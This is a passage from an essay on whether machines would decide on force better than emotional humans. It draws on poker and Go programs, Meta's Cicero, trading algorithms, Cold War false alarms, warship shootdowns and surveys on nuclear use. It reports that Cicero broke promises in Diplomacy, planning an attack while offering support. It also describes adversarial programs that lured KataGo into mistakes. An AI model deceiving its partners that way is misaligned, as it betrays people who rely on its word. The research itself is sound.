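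2. During a match, the blueprint guided the early betting in each hand. For later betting, Libratus solved a more detailed version of the remaining game, checking that the new solution fitted the blueprint.
3. At night, the program calculated responses to bets that its opponents had used and its blueprint had covered poorly.

In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, a player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average over many hands, whatever the opponent does. Libratus only approximated such a strategy, but it did not need to read its opponents' faces or detect their fear.

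Its successor, Pluribus, played six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) again started with self-play, which produced a blueprint strategy. During a hand, Pluribus searched a few moves ahead and accounted for each opponent possibly switching to one of several styles of play. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $150 in rented computing.

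The two programs' main results are below. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes.

| | Libratus (2017) | Pluribus (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Four professionals, one at a time | Thirteen professionals, five at a time |
| **Hands** | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| **Average winnings per 100 hands** | 14.7 big blinds | About 4.8 big blinds |

Libratus's margin was very unlikely to have been luck. The Gradient's *Libratus* puts its statistical significance at 99.98 percent. Pluribus's margin is less certain, because its standard error was about 2.5 big blinds even after a correction that removed much of the luck. But in another test, two famous professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and Carnegie Mellon University reported that the program beat both.

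Smithsonian Magazine reported that Darren Elias, one of those two, attributed Pluribus's success to its ability to mix its actions randomly and consistently, which most people can't do. Scharre (2023) adds in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that Libratus varied its bets far more than people do and sometimes bet twenty times the pot. Both explanations are more about calculation than calm, although a calm player would find it easier to take each action as often as they should.

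### Tilt

Poker players use "tilt" to mean the bad play that often follows anger at a loss. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009) found in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* that experienced online players typically played less cautiously after losing a big pot. The healthy players in Shiv's coin game instead bet less after a loss. Losing can therefore push people toward too much risk or too little, and a program that ignores past losses avoids both.

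Laakasuo, Palomäki and Salmela (2015), in *Emotional and Social Factors Influence Poker Decision Making Accuracy*, tested whether anger itself harms poker decisions. They had 459 people read either an infuriating story or a neutral one and then solve poker problems. Anger made their answers less accurate only when a pair of moving eyes on the screen seemed to watch them. More experienced players answered more accurately. The anger in this experiment came from reading a story, not from losing one's own money.

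Nobody has shown that tilt decided the matches against Libratus or Pluribus. Players reach the top partly by learning to control it, yet all four of Libratus's opponents lost. Even a perfectly calm person could not have done Libratus's calculations. Tilt probably explains more of the gap between a program and an ordinary player than between a program and a champion.

### Game-playing programs since then

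Professional poker players now study with software that computes near-equilibrium play, and programs have mastered games with much more hidden information than poker. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota and colleagues, 2025) reports play far above the human level in Stratego, a board wargame in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Training the program cost a few thousand dollars.

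Strong programs can still have strange weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into a mistake that a human amateur would notice. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat leading Go programs without a computer's help. KataGo's losses came from a gap in its training, not from fear or overconfidence, which it doesn't have.

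Scharre describes a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a set of agents that won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games of Dota 2, a team battle game. Whenever the game's developer changed its characters or maps, OpenAI's engineers had to rework the model.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

Financial markets offer a closer comparison, because people and programs trade the same shares under the same rules. Human investors make a well-documented mistake called the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen.

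Terrance Odean measured investors' reluctance to sell at a loss in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), using 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. For days when an investor sold something, Odean compared the share of available gains the investor took with the share of available losses. The investors took 14.8 percent of their gains but only 9.8 percent of their losses. This habit reduced their returns, because over the next year the winners they had sold returned 3.4 percentage points more than the losers they had kept.

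In *Human vs. Machine: Disposition Effect among Algorithmic and Human Day Traders* (2022), Karolis Liaudinskas compared human and algorithmic professional day traders, using data from the Copenhagen Stock Exchange that recorded each transaction to the millisecond. The humans had a substantial disposition effect, while the algorithms had virtually none. The effect harmed trading results, so it was a mistake by the traders' own standard.

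This is better evidence than the dogfights that machines do better without emotion, because choosing which position to close does not depend mainly on reaction time. But emotion is only part of the explanation. Liaudinskas attributed the gap partly to the way people value losses and the pleasure of cashing in a gain, but also to a belief that prices tend to return to their earlier level. A calm trader could hold that belief too, and a programmer who held it could write it into an algorithm.

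The algorithms also followed rules that someone had chosen before any loss occurred. People can set such rules for themselves. In a laboratory experiment, *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (2017), Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy let people set orders that would automatically sell an asset at a chosen price, which reduced the disposition effect. Some of the algorithms' advantage may therefore come from setting rules early, though faulty trading programs have also lost large sums within an hour.

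Payne observed that governments losing a war may hold on in the same way as investors who keep bad shares. But a government that gives up one position might invite a challenge to the next, a risk investors don't face when they sell. This makes refusing to accept a loss harder to classify as a mistake when opponents are watching.

### Traders who manage their emotions

If emotion only hinders trading, the human traders who feel least should do best. Lo, Repin and Steenbarger (2005), in *Fear and Greed in Financial Markets*, tested part of this idea by asking 80 volunteers from a five-week online course for day traders to fill in daily surveys about their feelings. Those who reacted more intensely to both gains and losses had significantly worse results. No personality type stood out as best for trading.

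The finding supports keeping reactions moderate, but it is only a correlation, and bad trades may have caused the strong feelings rather than resulted from them. In an earlier study, *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing* (2002), Lo and Repin attached sensors to ten professional traders at work. Even the experienced traders reacted physically to sharp market movements, so expertise had not made them unemotional.

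For *Thinking, Feeling and Deciding* (2011), Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues interviewed 118 traders at four investment banks in London to learn how good traders handle emotional reactions. Better performers tended to deal with emotion early, for instance by changing how they looked at a situation before the feeling took hold. Weaker performers more often tried to suppress a feeling they already had. The researchers argue that suppression keeps traders from using feelings as clues when they make intuitive judgments.

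*Emotion Regulation and Trader Expertise* (2012) measured traders' heartbeats while they worked. A pattern of heartbeat variation associated with better emotional control was stronger in experienced traders and weaker when markets were volatile. Experienced traders may have learned this control, or traders without it may have left the job.

Working traders who regulate their emotions do better than those overwhelmed by them. None of the studies includes a trader without emotions, so they can't show whether such a trader would do even better.

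### Why a crisis is different

Dogfight simulations, poker and day trading have fixed rules, an undisputed score and many repetitions. Programs can practise under the same conditions in which they will later play, and small advantages have time to add up. Based on the standard error of Pluribus's poker match against professionals, the luck left in a single hand was about 2.5 big blinds, roughly fifty times the program's average advantage of 0.048 big blinds per hand. Its better strategy would therefore barely affect the result of one hand.

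An international crisis happens once, and the people in it may not agree on what counts as winning. Officials can also take actions that no one listed beforehand, such as a secret offer or a bluff through a third country. Designers could have a machine practice on millions of simulated crises, but the practice would be only as good as their assumptions about how governments behave. The guarantee behind Libratus's strategy also doesn't apply, because it requires that one side's loss be the other's gain, and in a crisis, as in chicken, both sides can lose badly or both can avoid disaster.

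### Cicero and the need for allies

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, removes one of these differences. Seven players negotiate privately, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. A player needs allies to win but can break any promise. Scharre notes that programs for games like this have to learn from human data, because an agent trained only against itself plays differently from people.

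Meta's Cicero was the first program to reach a human level in the full game. Its developers describe it in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022). Cicero predicted from the board and the conversation what each player was likely to do. It then planned by giving each possible strategy a score:

score = expected result − λ × distance from typical human play

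The program would consider only the expected result if λ were zero and would just imitate people if λ were very large. Cicero used a value in between, so it looked for good moves that still made sense to human partners. A language model then wrote messages that matched the plan, and filters removed many of the bad ones.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, more than double the other players' 12.4 percent, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Andrew Goff, a former world champion who helped to build it, observed that human players often go soft or want revenge and that Cicero never did. This supports the argument that machines do better without emotion. But Cicero needed records of thousands of human games to predict what its partners, including those who felt resentment and loyalty,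 would accept.

Cicero's skill at cooperation is less clear. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but mostly through tactics, and it was weaker at persuasion and deception. Its developers had tried to make it largely honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, found games in which it broke promises, including one where it offered England support while planning an attack with Germany.

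A Diplomacy player who feels no guilt can drop an ally as soon as a better move appears. In an anonymous league, the ally cannot identify that player in the next game and refuse to deal with them, but a government that breaks a promise will have to negotiate with the same neighbours for decades.

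## Histories of crises and mistaken attacks

The crews of warships and missile-warning centres have had to decide whether they were under attack before anyone could know. In several famous Cold War cases, someone held back and the danger passed. Other crews have mistakenly held fire during a real attack or shot down an airliner.

### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers and aircraft trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The destroyers dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The submarine's crew had lost touch with Moscow, the batteries were almost empty, and men were fainting in temperatures of 45 to 50 °C.

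The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the man who led the radio intelligence team on board. After about four hours, an explosion stronger than the others shook the submarine. Captain Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and furious, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that war might already have begun. He then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

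Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, American planes startled Savitsky, who called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed the captain, so the order never reached the torpedo officer. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that collects declassified documents, points out that neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed this exchange.

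Arkhipov gave his only known public account in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says the planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells. Captain Savitsky's instructions allowed him to use conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack, so he had to judge whether this gunfire was an attack. Arkhipov thought that Savitsky could have dived on instinct, and that nobody would have asked where the shells had been going once the boat was under water. But searchlights blinded Savitsky, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the planes were firing past the boat. Arkhipov didn't mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part.

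The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the popular version, in which a launch required all the officers to approve and Arkhipov refused. None of the three accounts above includes that rule or a refusal. An Archive text reposted in Daily Kos' *National Security Archive* (2003) gives a different rule, under which the crew could use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans had holed the hull.

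In all three accounts, strong feeling made firing more likely. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov helped by staying calm and reading the American signals correctly. Chance also helped, since a blocked stairway and a dazzling light can delay an order even when no one doubts it.

### NORAD's false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how it checked warnings. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles, so a false reading in one was unlikely to appear in the other. If the data were worrying, duty officers at four command posts held a conference. More serious warnings led to a second kind of conference, with senior commanders, and only a third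 kind included the president.

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a huge Soviet attack fed its data into the live warning displays. According to an official memo published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and followed the procedures for alerting forces and verifying a mass raid. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The radar stations detected no missiles, and low tension with Moscow had made some officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack.

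Newspapers reported that a technician had caused the failure by loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the night reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. According to Robert Gates's memoir, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he wanted confirmation before waking Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide. A minute before he planned to phone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, dated the calls to November 1979, while Kimball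 (2019) dates them to June 1980.

Before dawn on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. The duty controller had bomber crews start their engines within two minutes. NORAD's screens showed no missiles. Displays at the Pentagon later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

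Officers told the Senate investigators that they had rejected the data for three reasons:

- the satellites and radars had detected nothing
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack
- different command posts were seeing different attacks

A faulty chip had put 2s where the messages should have contained zeros. NORAD then installed an automatic check for the error, but it failed when the error recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

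Hart and Goldwater denied that these alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, and Peter Huessy, an advocate of American land-based missiles, has used their report to argue that others exaggerate the danger. Scott Sagan of Stanford University, however, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the same alarm had come during a serious crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test.

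### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. A siren sounded, and his screen showed an American missile launch, rated at the highest level of reliability, and then four more launches.

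Petrov's instructions were to judge by the computer readouts and report any attack to his commanders. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that each second of delay left them less time. At first, he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he could not move and felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan. He then telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

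Contrary to some retellings, Petrov did not keep silent. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the system had also automatically alerted the general staff, and he reached his decision in less than five minutes.

Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* explains that Petrov doubted the alert mainly because a real American first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and radar operators had told him they saw nothing. The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which struck him as too good to be true.

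RFE/RL reports that Petrov also said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Nobody can tell whether that feeling came before his reasons or summed them up. He froze at first, which looks like fear, but his inference about the five missiles would have been just as good if he had been calm.

The small size of the apparent attack did not prove that the alarm was false. Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond, and built Perimeter for that reason, so a small first salvo was conceivable. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. At those odds, he was right to report a malfunction only if a mistaken war would be at least as bad as failing to answer a real attack. A different report might not have led to a launch anyway, because his superiors could have checked the same radars.

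### Two American warships

A little over a year before the Vincennes fired on an airliner, the crew of another American ship in the Persian Gulf made the opposite mistake. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi aircraft. The rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend his ship against an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to fire. The crew radioed two warnings in the last minutes but did not fire, and two Exocet missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. Iraq, then on friendly terms with Washington, called the attack a mistake.

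The watch team had little reason to be afraid until very late. Iraqi aircraft often flew through the area to attack ships trading with Iran and had never attacked an American warship, so the team expected this aircraft to pass. The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew could have defended the ship, and they blamed its officers for failing to do so. The error was closer to complacency than to moral reluctance or nervous hesitation, and some anxiety might have helped.

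After the attack on the USS Stark, the Navy stressed to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The crew had received warnings that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. They identified the aircraft as an F-14, and it did not answer their radio calls. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after it took off. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

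The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but members of the crew told Rogers that it was descending toward the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, attributed this partly to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", which means reading data to fit an attack that one already expects. Once someone had reported a military identification signal, the crew treated later information as confirming it. Iran denied that shooting down the airliner was an honest error and took the United States to the International Court of Justice.

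The officers of the Stark had also interpreted an aircraft according to what they expected, but they expected it to be harmless. Stress can strengthen scenario fulfilment by leaving people less attention for contrary evidence, yet the Stark's crew made a similar error without that stress. The commander of the frigate USS Sides, which was near the Vincennes but outside the gunfight, had similar information and correctly judged that the airliner was not a threat.

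### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air-defence crews were expecting an American attack because Iran had fired missiles a few hours earlier at Iraqi bases housing American troops. One crew outside Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

According to Iran's accident report, the crew had moved their missile unit and failed to realign its radar, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the unit. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the shooting, but they did not accept that one operator's errors explained it, because Iran had left its airspace open to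 airliners.

Fear of an imminent attack probably made the operator quicker to fire, though we can only guess at his state of mind. The misaligned radar would have misled a calm operator too.

### What a machine would have done

Any answer depends on how a programmer would have turned each procedure into instructions. The following are reasonable guesses:

| | A machine following the written procedure | A machine with better sensors or a rule to wait |
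|---|---|---|
| **B-59** | Fires or holds back, depending on how the programmer defined an armed attack | Detects that the shells are missing and holds fire |
| **NORAD, 1979** | Alerts forces, then stands down when the radars show nothing | Does the same, perhaps sooner |
| **NORAD, 1980** | Starts the bombers' engines on the first false display | Compares the display with the sensors and leaves the engines off |
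| **Petrov** | Reports an attack | Waits a few minutes for ground radar |
| **Stark** | Warns the aircraft and probably fires if it keeps coming | Better sensors detect the missile launches; a rule to wait loses the ship |
| **Vincennes** | May fire, because the aircraft is approaching and not answering | Registers a climbing airliner and holds fire |
| **Flight 752** | Does not fire, because approval has not arrived | Identifies an airliner from its transponder signal |

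The Vincennes case best supports advocates of machine decisions, because the computer had the right data and stressed people misreported them. Following the procedure would also have saved flight 752. But a machine told to treat every approaching aircraft that doesn't respond as hostile could have shot down flight 655 even without stress. Automated identification can also fail, as it did in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft.

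The alarms of June 1980 came from a fault in the equipment that passed on the sensors' results, so comparing two sources would have prevented them, while better sensors would not. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Afterwards it told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's message with the sensor data, a rule that a machine could easily follow.

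A programmer could also write Petrov's inference into a machine, as a rule that a warning of five missiles is more likely to be a malfunction than an attack. Somebody would have to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned it could begin an attack with five missiles so that the machine would probably treat the warning as a malfunction.

Waiting for confirmation would probably have prevented most of the false alarms and mistaken shootings, but it would not have helped the Stark. A missile crossing the last few miles to a ship leaves no time to gather more evidence, which is why navies give close-range defensive guns an automatic mode. A government whose submarines can survive a first strike has more time to wait, because it could still retaliate afterward.

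### Orlando's argument for disobedience

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in *Survival* (2026), the journal of the London research institute IISS, that human judgment has been crucial in averting nuclear war. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he reasons that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and that people provide the last of these. They can depart from instructions that make no sense, as Petrov did. In his view, doubt, fear and caution therefore help keep deterrence stable, although they look like defects, while an AI system has trouble with situations its designers did not foresee.

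Orlando would let AI analyse intelligence but not decide on a launch. He accepts that nobody could guarantee a ban, and suggests that an attacker who suspected automatic retaliation would be more cautious. The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because it implies that a lack of hesitation helps deter attacks.

The cases suggest that much of the credit Orlando gives to disobedience belongs to checks built into the procedure. NORAD's officers mostly followed their instructions, which told them to compare sensors and confer. In one of Orlando's own examples, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and triggered a warning, but the radar station corrected the error before NORAD had informed the president. Petrov did depart from his instructions, but a better procedure would have told him to wait for the ground radar.

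Departures from procedure can also kill people, and a commander cannot encourage only the ones that will turn out well. The operator who shot down flight 752 fired without approval, and Savitsky might have fired a nuclear torpedo without orders from Moscow.

This reply only partly answers Orlando, because people write procedures for the failures they can imagine. Even when NORAD's engineers knew which error they wanted to catch in June 1980, their automatic check missed it. Hart and Goldwater asked whether checklists could cover every scenario, and wanted officers trained to balance them with judgment. Orlando's examples support keeping a person who can refuse to act on an implausible warning. They give much less support to letting a person attack when the procedure forbids it, and a two-person rule can allow such refusals without allowing forbidden attacks.

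### The missing count

Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. Petrov received international awards. People remember such cases because the disaster they imagine is so large, while the harm from hesitation is usually smaller and spread over many events. Suppose that hesitation prevents one shooting that would have killed 300 people, but leads to ten deaths in each of 30 other engagements. Hesitation has then caused as many deaths as it prevented, but the prevented shooting is likely to get more attention.

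Discounting a warning has done harm in some well-known cases, including the attacks on the Stark and Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft, and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was expecting American bombers from California, told them not to worry. The planes were Japanese, although his inference was as reasonable as Petrov's.

Judging hesitation fairly would require a count of comparable warnings, sorted by whether the attack was real and whether the person acted or held back. No such count exists. Governments keep many incidents secret, and Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. Officers who quickly clear a false alarm rarely attract attention. In March 1980, for instance, one Soviet test missile briefly appeared to threaten North America, and the threat assessment conference call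 ended after five minutes. In a memo to Brzezinski, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that the procedures had worked well in the White House.

Senators Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 first-level conferences on possible threats to North America. Four warnings led to the second, more serious kind of conference, and none to the kind that included the president. None of these warnings came from a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right every time. The figures therefore can't show how well the same people would have recognised a real attack. The senators themselves worried about whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began amid false data.

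The record of nuclear alarms is one-sided because a mistaken launch could have killed many of the people who would have studied it. Historians have only near misses to study, because hesitation, good procedure or luck worked each time. The fact that people survived the Cold War is therefore weak evidence of how often a frightened or doubtful officer would make the right choice.

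## Surveys of soldiers, the public and legislators

Survey researchers can ask thousands of people the same question and change one detail for half of them to see whether their answers change, which historians of crises cannot do. But respondents face no consequences for a wrong answer, and soldiers may not admit what they have done.

### Riflemen who did not fire

The American military historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that most infantrymen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy. He estimated that about 15 percent fired in a typical engagement, and 25 percent in the best companies. He said he had interviewed some 400 companies soon after they fought. Marshall thought fear of killing held men back more than fear of dying. In his view, an ordinary man learns from childhood that killing is wrong, and at the decisive moment he becomes a conscientious objector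 without realising it.

If Marshall was right, replacing riflemen with machines would remove a great deal of restraint. The US Army treated his claim as a training problem and taught recruits to shoot at man-shaped targets that popped up without warning. Marshall later reported that more than half of the riflemen in Korea fired.

Marshall's evidence has not held up. The historian Roger Spiller searched Marshall's papers for *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) and found no sign that Marshall had counted who fired. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking about it. Spiller concluded that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention". In *Canadians Under Fire* (2009), Robert Engen found little sign of widespread refusal to shoot in questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same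 war.

Even an honest count would not have shown why a man held his fire, since he might have seen no target or wanted to stay hidden. Some soldiers have certainly spared an enemy out of fellow feeling, though nobody knows how often this happens. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear view of a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, although the laws of war would have allowed it. He wrote that he had come to shoot "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers did not look like one.

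### Anger and mistreatment in Iraq

There is better evidence that some feelings make soldiers behave worse. Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, US Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Their report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), was the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics. About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated civilians or damaged property unnecessarily, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

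The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had symptoms of mental illness were "nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants" (*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*, 2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a civilian.

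The Sun Journal reported that 62 percent of the soldiers and 66 percent of the Marines knew someone who had been killed or badly injured, or had a casualty in their own team. The survey found more ethical violations among those who had lost a team member. The next survey in the series again linked anger to unethical behaviour, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment*.

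Removing anger might leave most of the mistreatment in place. If a third of the troops were very angry and mistreated civilians twice as often as the others, an overall rate of 10 percent would mean 15 percent among the angry and 7.5 percent among the rest. If anger caused the whole difference, removing it would lower the overall rate to 7.5 percent, a reduction of one quarter. The real effect could be smaller, because heavy combat may both anger soldiers and bring them into more confrontations with civilians. The true rate of mistreatment was probably above 10 percent, since some who took part would not have admitted it even in a survey.

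### Arkin's robot and the frightened mother

Ronald Arkin used this survey in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) to argue that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In his view, a robot would not feel anger over a dead comrade, want revenge, or misread data to fit an expected attack, as the Vincennes crew did. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which many of the soldiers surveyed said they would not do.

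Arkin's best point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching without slowing down may have to choose between risking his life and shooting what could be a family. A robot can let the car come closer, because the worst outcome is losing the robot. Even a calm soldier has good reason to protect himself, so the robot has this advantage over him too, as long as commanders are willing to lose the robot.

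Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke a list of rules taken from the laws of war. He left anger and fear out of the robot but gave it a number he called guilt. The number rose when an attack did more harm than predicted, and once it passed a limit, the system stopped using the weapon responsible.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued the opposite in *Losing Humanity* (2012), saying that compassion is a check on killing civilians and that machines lack it. In one of their examples, a mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running toward it. They also warned that a dictator could order robots to fire on a crowd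 when human troops might refuse.

The example of the mother combines understanding what is happening with caring about it. A machine that could tell a toy gun from a real one would not need compassion to hold its fire. Compassion itself matters when the law permits a killing, as it did for Orwell, or when the order is criminal. The warning about dictators is harder for Arkin to answer, because whoever owns the robot also controls the rules in its governor.

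The Iraq survey's published findings cannot show how the two effects compare, because they cover harm that soldiers reported doing but not times when pity stopped them from doing harm.

### Would the public use nuclear weapons?

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether the nuclear taboo is a moral constraint for Americans or only one consideration they weigh against others. The study made a hypothetical nuclear strike more useful and examined whether respondents still objected.

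Their respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half preferred it. For many of them, the nuclear taboo was a preference they would give up for a better chance of success.

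In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino used far higher civilian death tolls. They asked Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran in which the United States could either keep fighting, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill 2 million.

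*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger version of this experiment, run in 2024 with 2,957 Americans. All respondents read that the United States would win the ground war anyway. The expected number of American deaths varied from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention American deaths. Respondents first saw only one bomb, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

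| American deaths expected in the ground war | Chose the bomb that kills 100,000 | Chose the bomb that kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Not mentioned** | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| **40,000** | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support for the bomb was lower than in the 2017 study, though the two studies used different survey companies and somewhat different scenarios. Roughly 70 percent of all choices were to continue the ground war, and many respondents said that killing civilians was wrong even if it saved troops. The taboo therefore seems to morally constrain some people but not others.

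Support for the bomb also rose with the wish to punish. Respondents answered questions about eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as those who held one or none. More than 40 percent of this punitive group chose it even when it would save only 100 soldiers. Overall, Republicans chose the bomb that would kill 100,000 people about twice as often as Democrats, but among the most punitive members of each party the rates were nearly identical, at about 47 percent.

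This somewhat supports the idea that a machine without vengeful feelings would show more restraint, although several of the eight items measure political views as well as a taste for punishment. Two machines without feelings could still choose differently, solely because their programmers had them count different lives. A machine programmed to count every life equally would have continued the ground war in every version, if it considered only the deaths listed in the story. A machine programmed to count only American lives would have dropped the bomb whenever the story said that doing so would save any.

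### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses "psychic numbing" to mean that feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues reported an experiment in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997) in which people placed a higher value on aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

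Numbing could change a decision about war. Suppose a person's concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, and she gives American deaths twice the weight of Iranian ones. Losing 40,000 soldiers then counts as 2 × √40,000 = 400, while killing 100,000 Iranians counts as √100,000 ≈ 316, so she prefers the bomb. Without numbing, she would count the soldiers' deaths as 80,000 and the Iranians' as 100,000, and reject it. Even with numbing, she would refuse to kill 2 million Iranians, which counts as about 1,414.

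The 2024 survey results partly fit this account. The number of civilian deaths made little difference when few American lives were at stake, but more once expected American losses reached 8,000. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also reports that people were less willing to use the bomb to reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers.

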